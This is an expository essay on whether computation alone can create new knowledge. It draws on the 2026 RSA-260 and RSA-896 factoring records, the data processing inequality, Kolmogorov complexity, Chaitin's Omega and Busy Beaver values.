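# Whether Computation Alone Can Create New Knowledge

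## What does it mean for computation to create new knowledge?

Asking whether computation alone can create new knowledge means asking whether people, computers or AI models can discover anything new by working only with what they already have, without new observations, experiments or conversations. Some people argue from information theory, the mathematical study of information that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, that they cannot. Others point to mathematicians, who seem to find new things this way. The dispute is old, but AI has given it some practical importance, because the answer affects how far a very capable system could get without laboratories, instruments or other people.

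Factoring a small number illustrates most of the difficulty in this question. The number 10,403 is the product of two primes, but few people could name them on sight. Anyone can find them by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes until the twenty-sixth, 101, divides it exactly and gives 103. A quicker way is to notice that 102² is 10,404, one more than the number, so 10,403 = 102² − 1² = (102 − 1) × (102 + 1) = 101 × 103. Either way, the reader now has in mind a fact that wasn't there a minute earlier, and the only outside information they used was the number itself.

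In September 2026 two people factored RSA-260 and RSA-896, which have 260 and 270 decimal digits. As Cook's *New RSA number factored* explains, the figure after "RSA" sometimes counts decimal digits and sometimes bits. Both numbers came from lists that the security company RSA issued from 1991 on as a factoring challenge. (RSA encryption would fail if factoring were easy.) The company generated the numbers on a computer with no network connection and then destroyed the hard drive so that no record of the factors would survive.

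Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260 on 3 September, 35 years after the RSA Factoring Challenge opened. He published a technical account on 9 September. According to kjfriedo's Slovak summary of that account, *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, and open-source software that AI coding agents helped adapt for graphics processors (GPUs).

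The sieve works like the short cut above, but on a larger scale. It looks for two numbers, *x* and *y*, whose squares leave the same remainder when divided by the target *N*. Then *N* divides (*x* − *y*)(*x* + *y*), and there is a good chance that *x* − *y* shares exactly one prime factor with *N*, which a quick calculation extracts. For 10,403 the pair 102 and 1 is easy to spot. For RSA-260 the software had to construct a pair. It collected 13.85 billion relations between numbers that split into small primes, 8.3 billion of them distinct, then solved a system of equations with about 656 million rows to find a combination that made a square on both sides. This took about 4,900 GPU-days (one GPU-day is one processor running for a day). Lu ran many processors at once and finished in about two weeks, at an estimated cost of $414,000. Trial division would have needed about 10¹²⁷ divisions.

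RSA-896 was factored on 19 September. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives both 135-digit factors and credits the work to Weis and Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the effort took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, with Claude adapting existing factoring software for GPUs. The record-tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026) lists up to 2,048 GPUs for the run, and about 2,700 core-years on ordinary processors for RSA-250, the record from 2020. Core-years and GPU-years are different units, so these figures can't be compared directly. The site describes the year's records as "faster engineering, not a math break".

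Checking the answers took much less effort. Hall (2026) points out in *What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* that one division confirms that Lu's number is a factor.

The digits of RSA-896 determined its prime factors long before anyone was publicly known to have found them. Every whole number above 1 has exactly one set of prime factors, so only one answer was possible from the day RSA published the 270-digit number in 2001. RSA offered $75,000 for that answer until the challenge closed in 2007. The factors of RSA-280, the next number on the list, were still not publicly known at the start of December 2026, although anyone can download its 280 digits and only one pair of primes multiplies to give it.

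### Three senses of "new"

Did Lu and Weis create new knowledge? The dispute runs together three questions, and the factoring case gives a different answer to each.

One question is whether computation can reveal contingent facts about the world, meaning facts that could have been otherwise. No arithmetic on the digits of RSA-896 will yield the name of whoever operated the machine that generated it, or the weather outside, because the digits would have been the same with a different operator or different weather. Which primes the machine picked is also a contingent fact, but Weis recovered them from the published digits long after RSA had destroyed the disk. This was possible because a different pick would have produced different digits. So computation can certainly reveal contingent facts that the held data carry. The data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase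 its mutual information with the thing the data are about, bears most directly on whether computation can go further.

A separate question is whether computation can reveal consequences of what someone already accepts. A person with the 270 digits and the rules of arithmetic had everything from which the factors follow, but still could not have named them. This is usually called logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about a statement whose truth already follows from what the reasoner accepts. The factoring runs clearly removed some of it. People disagree about whether a consequence, once drawn, counts as new knowledge or only as old knowledge spelled out.

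Creating new knowledge could also mean making information someone already has usable. A telephone directory sorted by surname contains the answer to "whose number is this?", but its owner might need hours to find it. Sorting the same entries by number reduces the search to seconds, although it adds nothing about any subscriber that wasn't already printed.

RSA encryption rests on a gap of this kind, and 10,403 is large enough to show it. Let 10,403 be the public number and 7 the public exponent. Anyone can encrypt the message 5: raise it to the seventh power, which gives 78,125, and keep the remainder on division by 10,403, which is 5,304. Reversing the step takes a second exponent, and the standard recipe for it uses the factors. Subtract one from each, multiply the results (100 × 102 = 10,200), and find the number which, times 7, leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 10,200. That number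 is 8,743. Raise 5,304 to the power 8,743, keep the remainder on division by 10,403, and the message 5 comes back. An eavesdropper with 10,403, 7 and 5,304 has everything that fixes the message, and cannot read it without doing work equivalent to this. (With numbers this small the work is trivial, of course. With 617 digits, the size in common use, no one has publicly managed it.)

### Measuring information

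Philosophers distinguish necessary truths, which could not have been false, from contingent truths, which could have been. The equation 10,403 = 101 × 103 is a necessary truth. The electron's mass and the presence of RSA-896 on a list from 2001 are contingent facts.

Information theory has no such distinction in it. Its basic quantity is entropy, Shannon's measure, in bits, of how uncertain the value of a random quantity is. If the possible values have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

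*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has none. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one random quantity reduces the entropy of another, or in symbols *I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*), where the last term is the entropy of *X* that remains once *Y* is known. Two separate tosses of a fair coin have mutual information of zero. A toss and an accurate written record of it have 1 bit.

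By these definitions, a number's prime factors carry no information for anyone who already has the number, a result many people find odd. Suppose someone picks two different primes between 100 and 200 at random. There are 21 such primes and 210 possible pairs, so the entropy of the choice is log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. The person then announces the product, 10,403. Only one pair gives that product, so the remaining entropy is zero and the mutual information between product and pair is the full 7.7 bits. By this measure, even a listener who can't factor has nothing left to learn about the pair. Similarly, Lu's post of 3 September carried zero bits about the factors of RSA-260 to anyone who already had the 260 digits.

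Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string, does not depend on probabilities. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Factoring adds little information by this measure either. A short program can compute the two factors of RSA-896 from the number, and a shorter one can multiply them back together, so the number and the pair have nearly the same complexity. Only the program's length matters, not its running time, even if it runs for thirty GPU-years.

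### What counts as outside

Pure computation is processing that uses only inputs the system already holds, with no new observation, experiment or message from outside. For example, finding the factors of 10,403 by dividing it by one prime after another on paper is pure computation. Looking them up on the web uses external data, which is any input that carries evidence the system did not already hold. This distinction is clear enough for a person alone in a room with a pencil, but applying it to an AI model requires specifying what counts as part of the system and from what point in time inputs count as new.

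Training data are external during training. Afterwards, the model holds whatever its weights have kept of them, so a model that then reasons for a week with no further input is doing pure computation on a very large body of human observation. It isn't clear whether a model still holds a fact that appeared once in its training data and that it can no longer produce on request. A prompt is also external when it arrives and held from then on. If a user pastes in the digits of RSA-280, the digits are external data, but any factoring that follows is pure computation.

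A random seed, the number used to generate a model's random choices, comes from outside but carries no evidence about anything other than itself, so nobody could learn the mass of the electron from one. That might be a reason to ignore seeds, but a definition that leaves them out must justify this. Some search methods work better with random choices than without, and a long, truly random string raises the Kolmogorov complexity of whatever a system holds.

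Some tool results, such as a web search or a thermometer reading, bring in external data. A calculator only does arithmetic that the model could have done itself, more slowly, so it seems harmless to count it as part of the system. But tools that look like calculators can also take measurements. The coding agents on the RSA-260 project helped tune the software's parameters, which normally means running the code and timing it, and a timing is an observation of a physical machine. A strict reader could therefore deny that the project was pure computation from start to finish, even though the timings affected only the computing time needed to find the factors, not the factors themselves.

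The proof checker is probably the hardest case. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, tests every step of a formal mathematical proof and accepts or rejects the whole. It is a verifier, a procedure outside the generating model that decides whether an output is correct, as was the single division that confirmed Lu's factor. Lean's verdict follows from the proof and Lean's rules, so a model that has both could in principle work out the verdict alone. In practice, a model may produce ten attempted proofs with no reliable way to tell which are sound, and the verdicts then greatly affect what it can do next. Whether the verdict counts as outside input depends on whether the system is taken to be the model alone or the model and Lean together. A colleague's hint raises the same problem, since "Try 101" gives someone who already has the number 10,403 no Shannon information about its factors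 but is still a message from outside.

### The two positions

Popular arguments mostly leave out these distinctions. The blogger Andy Masley describes a common claim that AI models are only "regurgitating what already exists" because they learn by predicting the next word of human text. Masley replies that knowledge is justified true belief, a traditional but contested definition in philosophy, so any such belief that no one has held before is new knowledge. Masley's deliberately silly example is Claude's estimate that renovating Union Station in Washington costs about as much as half a billion restaurant avocado toasts. This isn't pure computation, because the renovation cost and the toast price came from sources and only the division was computed. Masley also suspects that the doubters really mean models can't create new concepts, and doubts that a current model could invent negative numbers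 if its training data held no hint of them. This claim about concepts is narrower, and someone could accept it along with everything Lu and Weis did.

Some argue from information theory that computation can rearrange, compress or lose the information in a system cut off from external data, but cannot add to it. On this view, truly new knowledge has to come from observation, experiment or other people.

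Their opponents hold that a reasoner knows only what it can state and justify, not everything that follows from its premises. On this view, a reasoner that answers a question nobody could answer before has discovered a new truth, even though the answer was already fixed.

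## What does the data processing inequality prove about AI models?

The case from information theory rests mostly on one theorem, the data processing inequality. It concerns three things in a row: some quantity *W* in the world, the data *D* that someone recorded about it, and an output *Y* that a person or machine produces from the data. The theorem has a single condition, which is that *Y* depends on *W* only through *D*. Anyone who already had the data would then learn nothing further about *W* from seeing the output. Mathematicians call this arrangement a Markov chain and write it *W* → *D* → *Y*. Whenever the condition holds,

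*I*(*W*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*W*; *D*)

so the output cannot carry more information about the world than the data did. In lecture slides on information theory, Xie sums this up as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference".

The proof takes a few lines. By the chain rule for mutual information, what *D* and *Y* together reveal about *W* equals what one of them reveals plus whatever the other adds to it. Either can come first, which gives two expressions for the same total:

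*I*(*W*; *D*, *Y*) = *I*(*W*; *D*) + *I*(*W*; *Y* | *D*)

*I*(*W*; *D*, *Y*) = *I*(*W*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *D* | *Y*)

The term *I*(*W*; *Y* | *D*) is the information the output adds about *W* for someone who already has the data, and the condition makes it zero. Therefore *I*(*W*; *D*) = *I*(*W*; *Y*) + *I*(*W*; *D* | *Y*). The last term can't be negative, so *I*(*W*; *Y*) is at most *I*(*W*; *D*). The two are equal only if the last term is zero, which means the output contains all the information about *W* that was in the data.

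Suppose *W* is the toss of a fair coin, and a clerk records the result with a 10% chance of error. Before anyone reads the record, the toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Afterwards the remaining entropy is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or 0.469 bits, so the record carries 0.531 bits about the toss. A colleague then copies the record, with the same chance of error. The copy is wrong if exactly one of them made an error, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the same calculation gives 0.320 bits for the copy. A perfect copy would keep all 0.531 bits, and nobody working only from the record can get more than that, however long they study it.

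### From the world to a model's output

A language model makes the chain one link longer. The world leaves traces in the training data, training turns the data into weights, and the weights produce the output. Applying the theorem at each link gives

*I*(*W*; output) ≤ *I*(*W*; weights) ≤ *I*(*W*; training data)

with any prompt counted among the data. The model's size, the training method and the time it spends reasoning don't appear in this formula, so none of them can raise the ceiling. No advance in AI will change that.

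The theorem is most useful when *W* is clearly random and the chain is clearly closed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes such a case. A publisher wants to teach new facts to a language model that subscribers already have, and sends them a short message from which to update its weights. The facts in the test were attributes of invented entities, which a program drew at random from finite lists after the model's release, so the model couldn't have known them. The updated weights therefore hold no more bits about those facts than the message contains. The paper notes that this bound applies to mutual information, not recall, and derives a limit on recall using Fano's inequality, which converts leftover uncertainty into a minimum error rate. (For the coin toss, 0.469 bits of leftover entropy mean that any guesser will be wrong at least 10% of the time.) If the facts were real news, the assumption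 that the model had no prior information about them would need its own justification, presumably because a model can guess some news from what it already knows.

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) applies the theorem to numerical records. If a model sees only a description of a table in words, it can't recover what the words leave out, whatever its size and however much computing it uses. For example, "Sales rose sharply in March" isn't enough to determine the March figure. A user can avoid this limit by pasting the table into the prompt. The paper argues that the model would still approach the table with habits it learned from prose. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem, because the model now has the table itself rather than a description of it. How well the model uses the table is an empirical question.

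*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) derives a ceiling for any language model task. The ceiling is the share of the correct answer's entropy that the prompt removes, and by the data processing inequality no model can exceed it. It is below 100% for a medical diagnosis, because the prompt leaves out facts that further tests could supply. It is below 100% for creative writing whatever the prompt contains, because readers differ and no single answer is correct. It is 100% for formal proofs and arithmetic, because the problem fixes the answer. As a rough check, Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the best models' scores had bunched together. The top scores were all nearly perfect in mathematics, while most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum. This fits the theory, although inconsistent marking of essays would produce much the same pattern.

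Stated rigorously, the data processing inequality therefore puts no limit on mathematics, which weakens any argument that uses it to deny that reasoning can lead to discoveries.

### The claim that a model cannot exceed its data

Popular versions of the argument go a good deal further. Holloway, in *Can AI Create its Own Information?* (2023), an article on the website Mind Matters, starts from a related theorem about entropy. Applying a function *F* to a random quantity *X* never raises its entropy, so *H*(*F*(*X*)) ≤ *H*(*X*). Training is a function *T* that turns a dataset *D* into a model, and generation is a function *G* that turns the model into new text. Hence

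*H*(*G*(*T*(*D*))) ≤ *H*(*T*(*D*)) ≤ *H*(*D*)

Holloway concludes that AI "never creates new information", that it will always be indebted to human creators, and that the singularity, here meaning the point at which AI takes over from human creativity, will never happen.

The entropy theorem is correct. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) states it for deterministic functions of discrete data. But the theorem doesn't show that a program's output contains nothing new. Suppose a dataset consists of two different primes between 100 and 200, picked at random and listed in increasing order, and a program multiplies them. If the primes are 101 and 103, the output is 10,403, a number that appears nowhere in the dataset. Each possible pair has its own product, so the output has the same 7.7 bits of entropy as the dataset, and Holloway's inequality holds even though the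 number is new.

The same algebra would apply to people. If a mathematician's thoughts are a function of what the mathematician has seen and read, mathematicians never create new information either. Someone could deny that human thought is such a function, but that claim about minds needs its own defence. To rule out the singularity, the argument would at least have to assume that the dataset never grows, and a system with a camera or a laboratory would keep adding to it.

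The August 2026 blog post *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence* reaches a similar conclusion from William Dembski's "law of conservation of information". Dembski's example is a treasure hunt. If the chance of finding the treasure unaided is *p*, and a good map raises it to *q*, then the chance of finding such a map is at most *p*/*q*. Suppose *p* is one in a million and *q* is one half. At most two searches in a million find a good map, and half of those lead to the treasure, so the overall chance is still at most one in a million. Searching first for a map to the map doesn't improve it.

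From this the post infers that an AI system's "functional information" can't exceed what people first put in, unless a conscious agent steps in to correct it. But the bound is about searchers who pick their maps blindly, and consciousness doesn't come into it. A metal detector would improve the odds too. The post itself allows that the knowledge behind a successful search can come from "other external sources" besides designers and training data, which seems to concede the point. (It also cites model collapse, the loss of diversity and accuracy when successive models train on their predecessors' unfiltered output, but whether that happens depends on how the training is done.)

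Listgarten (2024), who works on AI and biology, makes a more careful case in *The perpetual motion machine of AI-generated data*. People often ask whether AI could make up for the shortage of scientific data by generating more. Listgarten compares feeding a model's output straight back into the same model, with the same training objective, to trying to build a perpetual motion machine. Anyone who wants to use synthetic data should be able to explain where the new information comes from.

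Synthetic data can sometimes give a model new information. A researcher might add rotated copies of known protein structures to a dataset, which encodes the human belief that rotating a protein doesn't change it. A physics simulation can supply examples to a model that never learned the physics. Examples can also come from another model that may have seen different data, and an outside filter can remove bad ones. Listgarten therefore objects only to a closed loop that receives no outside information, which is a far narrower objection than Holloway's. Listgarten does think that going beyond current scientific knowledge will take "data that we don't already have", and so more experiments.

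Stone (2025), in *Why Bigger Training Sets Must Yield Diminishing Returns*, puts a number on what each piece of training data can contribute. Stone considers a system that sorts images into classes and must estimate the average of some feature in each class. If individual items vary with a standard deviation of σ, the average of *n* items has a standard deviation of about σ/√*n*. The entropy of a bell curve is a constant plus the logarithm of its standard deviation, so the entropy of the estimate is a constant minus ½ log₂ *n*. Adding one more item therefore supplies at most

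½ log₂((*n* + 1)/*n*) bits

which is 0.5 bits for the second item, 0.07 for the eleventh, and about 0.0000007 for the item after the millionth. By the data processing inequality, Stone argues, no choice of model or training algorithm can get more out of an item than it contains, so every AI system must suffer diminishing returns. Stone extends this to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from feedback on its actions, provided the environment stays constant.

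The derivation works for a single average. It doesn't support the claim about "any AI system" in Stone's abstract, because a model usually has more than one thing to learn. If every new record concerns a different coin toss, each adds 0.531 bits no matter how many came before. Text falls between these two cases. The thousandth description of Paris adds very little, while the first description of a newly found beetle may add a lot. The same is true of a constant environment with many things to discover. Even for a single average, the total information has no upper limit, because each doubling of the dataset adds another half a bit. Diminishing returns are common in practice, but Stone's formula measures the value of extra data, not how much a system can work out from the data it already has.

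### What the inequality leaves open

All these arguments treat knowledge as information about a random quantity, but a theorem of arithmetic isn't random. The statement 10,403 = 101 × 103 has a probability of 1 and an entropy of zero, so neither the data nor the output can carry any information about it. The inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0 whether a model prints the right factors or nonsense.

The data processing inequality doesn't prevent a system from solving an arithmetic problem, even when the problem is chosen at random. The product of two randomly chosen primes determines which primes they were, so the inequality allows a system that has the product to find both. Whether a particular system can do so depends on its algorithms and computing time.

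Finzi and colleagues see a similar gap in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess without any human games. It started from the rules and a learning algorithm, which take little space to write down, and came to play better than any person, with megabytes of learned weights. By Shannon's measure, it had learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues attribute this to the measure's assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. They propose epiplexity, which measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn.

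For contingent facts, the inequality does limit a model to the information in its data, but the model can still be more accurate than any of the people it learned from, because their records can contain more information together than any one does alone. Suppose three clerks independently record the same coin toss, each with a 10% chance of error. One record carries 0.531 bits of information about the toss, two carry 0.742 and all three carry 0.862. The majority is wrong only if at least two clerks err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, so it is right 97.2% of the time, compared with 90% for each clerk. The majority vote carries only 0.816 of the available 0.862 bits, because it discards whether the clerks were unanimous.

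The benefit of combining the records depends largely on the clerks making their mistakes independently. If two of them copied the third, all three records together carry 0.531 bits, and the majority is right no more often than the third clerk alone. Likewise, a model that learns from a thousand web pages repeating one mistake can't correct it by comparing those pages.

Combining records can also yield answers that are in none of them. Listgarten describes how DeepMind trained AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 proteins with known structures, and how researchers could then test it on others they had held back from training. The regularities across the training set carried enough information to predict many of the held-back structures, and extracting that information took a great deal of computing.

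The old limit also stops applying once the system receives new data *E*, such as another reading, measurement or message. The theorem still holds, but the limit is now *I*(*W*; *D*, *E*), which is never less than *I*(*W*; *D*). Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare label this property "More data ⇒ More info". In the coin example, a system limited to 0.531 bits can reach 0.742 by asking one more independent clerk. An argument based only on a model's training data therefore implies little about a system that can search the web or run an experiment.

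Only some tools count as new inputs in this sense. Majumdar proves that extra context raises the ceiling on a task only if it carries information about the answer that the prompt lacked. Majumdar includes calculators among the tools that can do this, but the proof seems to rule them out, because a calculator's result follows entirely from the numbers someone types in.

People add information when they choose among a model's outputs. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good*, an essay on Gwern.net, gives the example of someone who picks one text out of 1,024, which adds at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. That isn't much, but millions of users make such choices.

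Random seeds are also inputs, but they add entropy without adding information about *W*. Suppose a program outputs the clerk's record together with a fresh coin toss. The record has 1 bit of entropy and the pair has 2, so entropy has increased, and Holloway's formula fails when the generator makes truly random choices. The data processing inequality still holds, because the toss is independent of *W* and the output carries the same 0.531 bits about it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that a process generates information when one message can lead to several others, but that this information adds nothing to what had survived about the earlier message.

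Most software makes its "random" choices by stretching a short seed with a fixed rule, so the whole process of generating text is deterministic, as Finzi and colleagues point out. A model with fixed weights, a fixed prompt and a 64-bit seed could write a million novels, and their combined entropy would be at most 64 bits. Entropy is therefore a poor measure of whatever readers might find new in the novels.

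A random seed can still be useful for finding things out. A program that tests numbers at random will eventually find the factors of 10,403. The seed determines which numbers the program tries and how long it takes, but every seed that leads to an answer leads to the same pair of primes.

Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, give a version of the theorem that allows for most of this. Let *M* be an unknown mechanism in the world, *D* the observations available to a learner, *B* its background information, and *Y* the output of any procedure that uses only *D*, *B* and randomness that is independent of *M* once these are given. Then

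*I*(*M*; *Y*) ≤ *I*(*M*; *D*, *B*)

They fully accept this bound, and they argue that there is no reason for a model that only learns to imitate its own output to get better. But they don't think the data processing inequality can settle such questions. A statistical predictor, a theorem prover and a program that searches for causes may all work from the same observations and obey the same bound, yet one may discover the mechanism behind those observations while the others never do. They write that the inequality is "not a method-selection theorem". They also define a measure of the information a learner can extract with limited computation, which can grow while the bound stays the same.

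Existing models don't seem to make full use of the information they already have. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, had models answer the same question up to 50 times and keep the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. With no outside feedback, this often beat the usual method of choosing the most likely word at each step. They agree that the procedure can't create information the model lacks, and attribute the gain to computation, since models are often better at recognising a good answer than at producing one.

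*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives an example from chess. A language model can learn to play fairly well from the games of Stockfish, a much stronger chess program, without searching through possible moves itself. The rules of chess already determine which moves are best, so a simple search program could work out all the information in the games from the rules, given enough time. The model benefits from Stockfish's calculations without repeating them.

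## Are there limits that no amount of computation can pass?

The data processing inequality has little to offer when the answer to a question isn't random. A similar result based on Kolmogorov complexity needs no probabilities, so it covers theorems as well as coin tosses. For any string *x* and any computable function *f*,

*K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*

Here *K*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *x*, and *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest program that turns any input *x* into *f*(*x*). Running the first program and then the second prints *f*(*x*), so *K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*, where *c* is the length of the few instructions that join them. The constant *c* depends on the programming language but not on *x* or *f*. The output can therefore be more complex than the input by at most the length of the program that processed it, plus *c*,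 however long that program runs.

This seems to leave mathematicians with little to discover. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a program can list every theorem that follows from it. The program generates all strings of symbols, shortest first, checks whether each is a valid proof, and prints the last line of each one that is. The program would fit on a few pages, so the complexity of the infinite list of theorems is at most a few pages.

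Yet almost nothing on the list is known to anyone. With an alphabet of 20 symbols, there are about 10¹³⁰ strings of 100 symbols, so the program would never reach a proof even that short. The inequality is true of the list, but it doesn't measure how much of the list anyone has read.

A single item can also be far more complex than the list it comes from. A one-line program that counts through all strings of 0s and 1s will eventually print every possible record of a million coin tosses. To print one chosen record and stop, the program would also have to contain the record's position in the list, which takes about a million bits to write down. So a short program can produce very complex strings, but only by producing all the others as well.

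### Chaitin's theorem and Omega

Most strings are complex, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Finzi and colleagues give a counting argument that fewer than one string in a thousand has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself. A record of two million coin tosses therefore almost certainly has a complexity above one million bits. But nobody can prove this about any particular record from the usual axioms of mathematics. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in the 1970s that for every sound formal theory there is some constant such that the theory can't prove that any particular string has a complexity above it.

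To see why, suppose the theory contains a proof that some string has complexity above one million bits. A program could then search the theory's proofs in order, stop at the first one of this kind, and print its string. The program has to contain the theory's axioms and rules, a search routine and the number one million. If these take 20,000 bits, the program has printed a string that supposedly no program under a million bits can print. So if the theory is sound, no such proof can exist. Raising the threshold to a billion widens the gap between the program's size and the threshold, since writing the larger number adds only about 10 bits.

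Chaitin also defined a number, Omega, that contains the answers to a vast range of mathematical questions. Omega is the probability that a computer eventually halts if coin tosses determine each bit of its program, in a language where each program marks its own end. The tosses produce any particular program of *n* bits with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so Omega is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that halt.

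A toy language with four programs shows how Omega works. The programs are 0, 10, 110 and 111, and only 0 and 110 halt, so Omega is 1/2 + 1/8, or 0.101 in binary. Someone who knows those three digits, but not which programs halt, can run all four side by side. Once 0 and 110 have halted, the total is 0.101. If 10 or 111 ever halted, the total would exceed Omega, so neither will.

The same method works for a real language. Anyone with the first *n* bits of Omega could run all programs in parallel until the total reached that value. If any other program of up to *n* bits halted later, it would add at least 2⁻ⁿ to the total, which is more than Omega's remaining digits allow, so none of those programs can halt. This would settle questions such as Goldbach's conjecture, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test these even numbers in turn and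 halt at the first exception, so the conjecture is true if and only if that program never halts.

No program can compute these digits, however. A computer can approach Omega from below by adding each program's contribution as it halts, but it has no general way of knowing which digits are final. A sound theory can prove the values of only finitely many of them. Grünwald and Vitányi's survey *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) describes Chaitin's version of this result for ordinary equations. There is an equation with a parameter *n* such that any sound theory can determine for only finitely many values of *n* whether the equation has finitely or infinitely many solutions.

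### Whether chance or insight could help

Using coin tosses to generate a single string almost always produces one of high complexity, which no short program can do. Levin writes in *Forbidden Information*, "Algorithms fail, but a set of dice does a perfect job!" This suggests a loophole in Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that extends Peano Arithmetic and settles every question of arithmetic, but it leaves open whether chance or human insight could provide such a set.

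Chance does work for some theories. Levin describes an artificial theory that no program can complete, but that a person could complete with 99% probability by choosing at random between the two axioms in each of a list of pairs. Kurt Gödel had more faith in insight than in chance. He wrote that new axioms keep becoming evident to mathematicians, and that perhaps "every clearly posed mathematical yes-or-no question is solvable in this way".

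Levin's answer uses mutual information between individual strings, which is the number of bits saved by describing two strings together instead of separately. No fixed program can increase a string's mutual information with a given target by more than a constant. Random choices hardly help, because the chance of gaining *k* bits beyond that constant is at most about 2⁻ᵏ, or one in a million for 20 bits.

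Levin then proves that any complete and consistent set of answers to questions of *n* bits contains nearly all the information in the first *n* bits of a number like Omega. Answering every 1,000-bit question by luck is therefore about as likely as guessing a 1,000-bit password. Unlike the artificial theory, Peano Arithmetic can't be completed by rolling dice.

That theorem covers only programs and random processes. To rule out human insight as well, Levin assumes the Independence Postulate, roughly that no physical process can yield significant information about a specific sequence that mathematics defines but no program can compute. *Outliers, Dynamics, and the Independence Postulate* (2022) applies the postulate to the contents of an entire mathematical library, which would then share a negligible amount of information with the full list of arithmetical truths. In a later paper, *Set Theory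 in the Foundation of Math; Internal Classes and External Sets* (2022), Levin rejects Gödel's suggestion outright.

Levin offers the postulate, a claim about the physical world, as a reasonable assumption, not a proven fact. Someone who thinks mathematical intuition goes beyond physics can reject it. But if it is true, it applies to observatories and laboratories as much as to computers. A physicist who searched nature for the digits of Omega would do no better than someone guessing them, so external data wouldn't get a system past this limit. The argument therefore does little to show that a reasoning system needs observation in particular.

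This limit also leaves much of mathematics unaffected. A library full of theorems can share almost no information with Omega, because the theorems all follow from a page or two of axioms. These results rule out a general method for settling all questions of a certain kind. A system can still find any theorem that follows from its axioms, given enough time, and it may settle many questions about particular programs by finding the right argument.

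### Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver function shows both what computation can reach and where it has to stop. It concerns Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that move along a tape, reading and writing 0s and 1s. A machine has a fixed number of states, and its state and the symbol under it determine what it does next. BB(*n*) is the largest number of steps that any *n*-state machine takes before halting, if it starts on a tape of 0s and does halt. (Some authors use the name for the number of 1s left on the tape.)

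No program can compute BB(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could also tell whether any *n*-state machine halts, by running it for BB(*n*) steps and checking whether it was still going. But it may be possible to find individual values. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody could find one that ran longer before halting. The next year the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that no one would ever prove this was the maximum.

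An online group of volunteers, most of them without academic posts, proved the fifth Busy Beaver value in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how. A five-state machine has ten instructions with 21 options each, so there are 21¹⁰, or about 16.7 trillion, possible machines. The group reduced these to 181,385,789 by leaving out machines that only duplicate the behaviour of others. They then had to determine whether each remaining machine halts and verify the result with the proof checker Coq.

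The machines that halt were easy, since a computer can simulate 47 million steps quickly. For the others, the group wrote programs that look for a set of tape configurations with three properties: it includes the starting configuration, no move leads out of it, and the machine doesn't halt anywhere in it. A machine with such a set runs forever. These programs failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no one could have learned whether it halts by watching it run. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), Marcelo Fornet used Claude in July 2026 to translate the proof into Lean for all but two of the machines, and Lean versions for those two followed later that month.

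The number 47,176,870 takes only 26 bits to write down, but anyone who has it and trusts it can determine by simulation whether each of the 16.7 trillion machines halts. Its value comes from the work done to establish it, which its length in bits doesn't measure.

The next value, BB(6), is still unknown. The record-holding machine, which a contributor known as mxdys found in June 2025, runs for too many steps to write in ordinary notation. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives the bound as 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, where *a*↑↑*b* means a tower of *b* copies of *a*, each the exponent of the one below. Nobody can determine BB(6) without also finding out whether another six-state machine, Antihydra, halts. That depends on how a certain sequence of numbers behaves, a question that resembles the Collatz problem, a notoriously hard puzzle about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones. Settling the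 Antihydra question may be merely difficult, or it may be impossible from the usual axioms.

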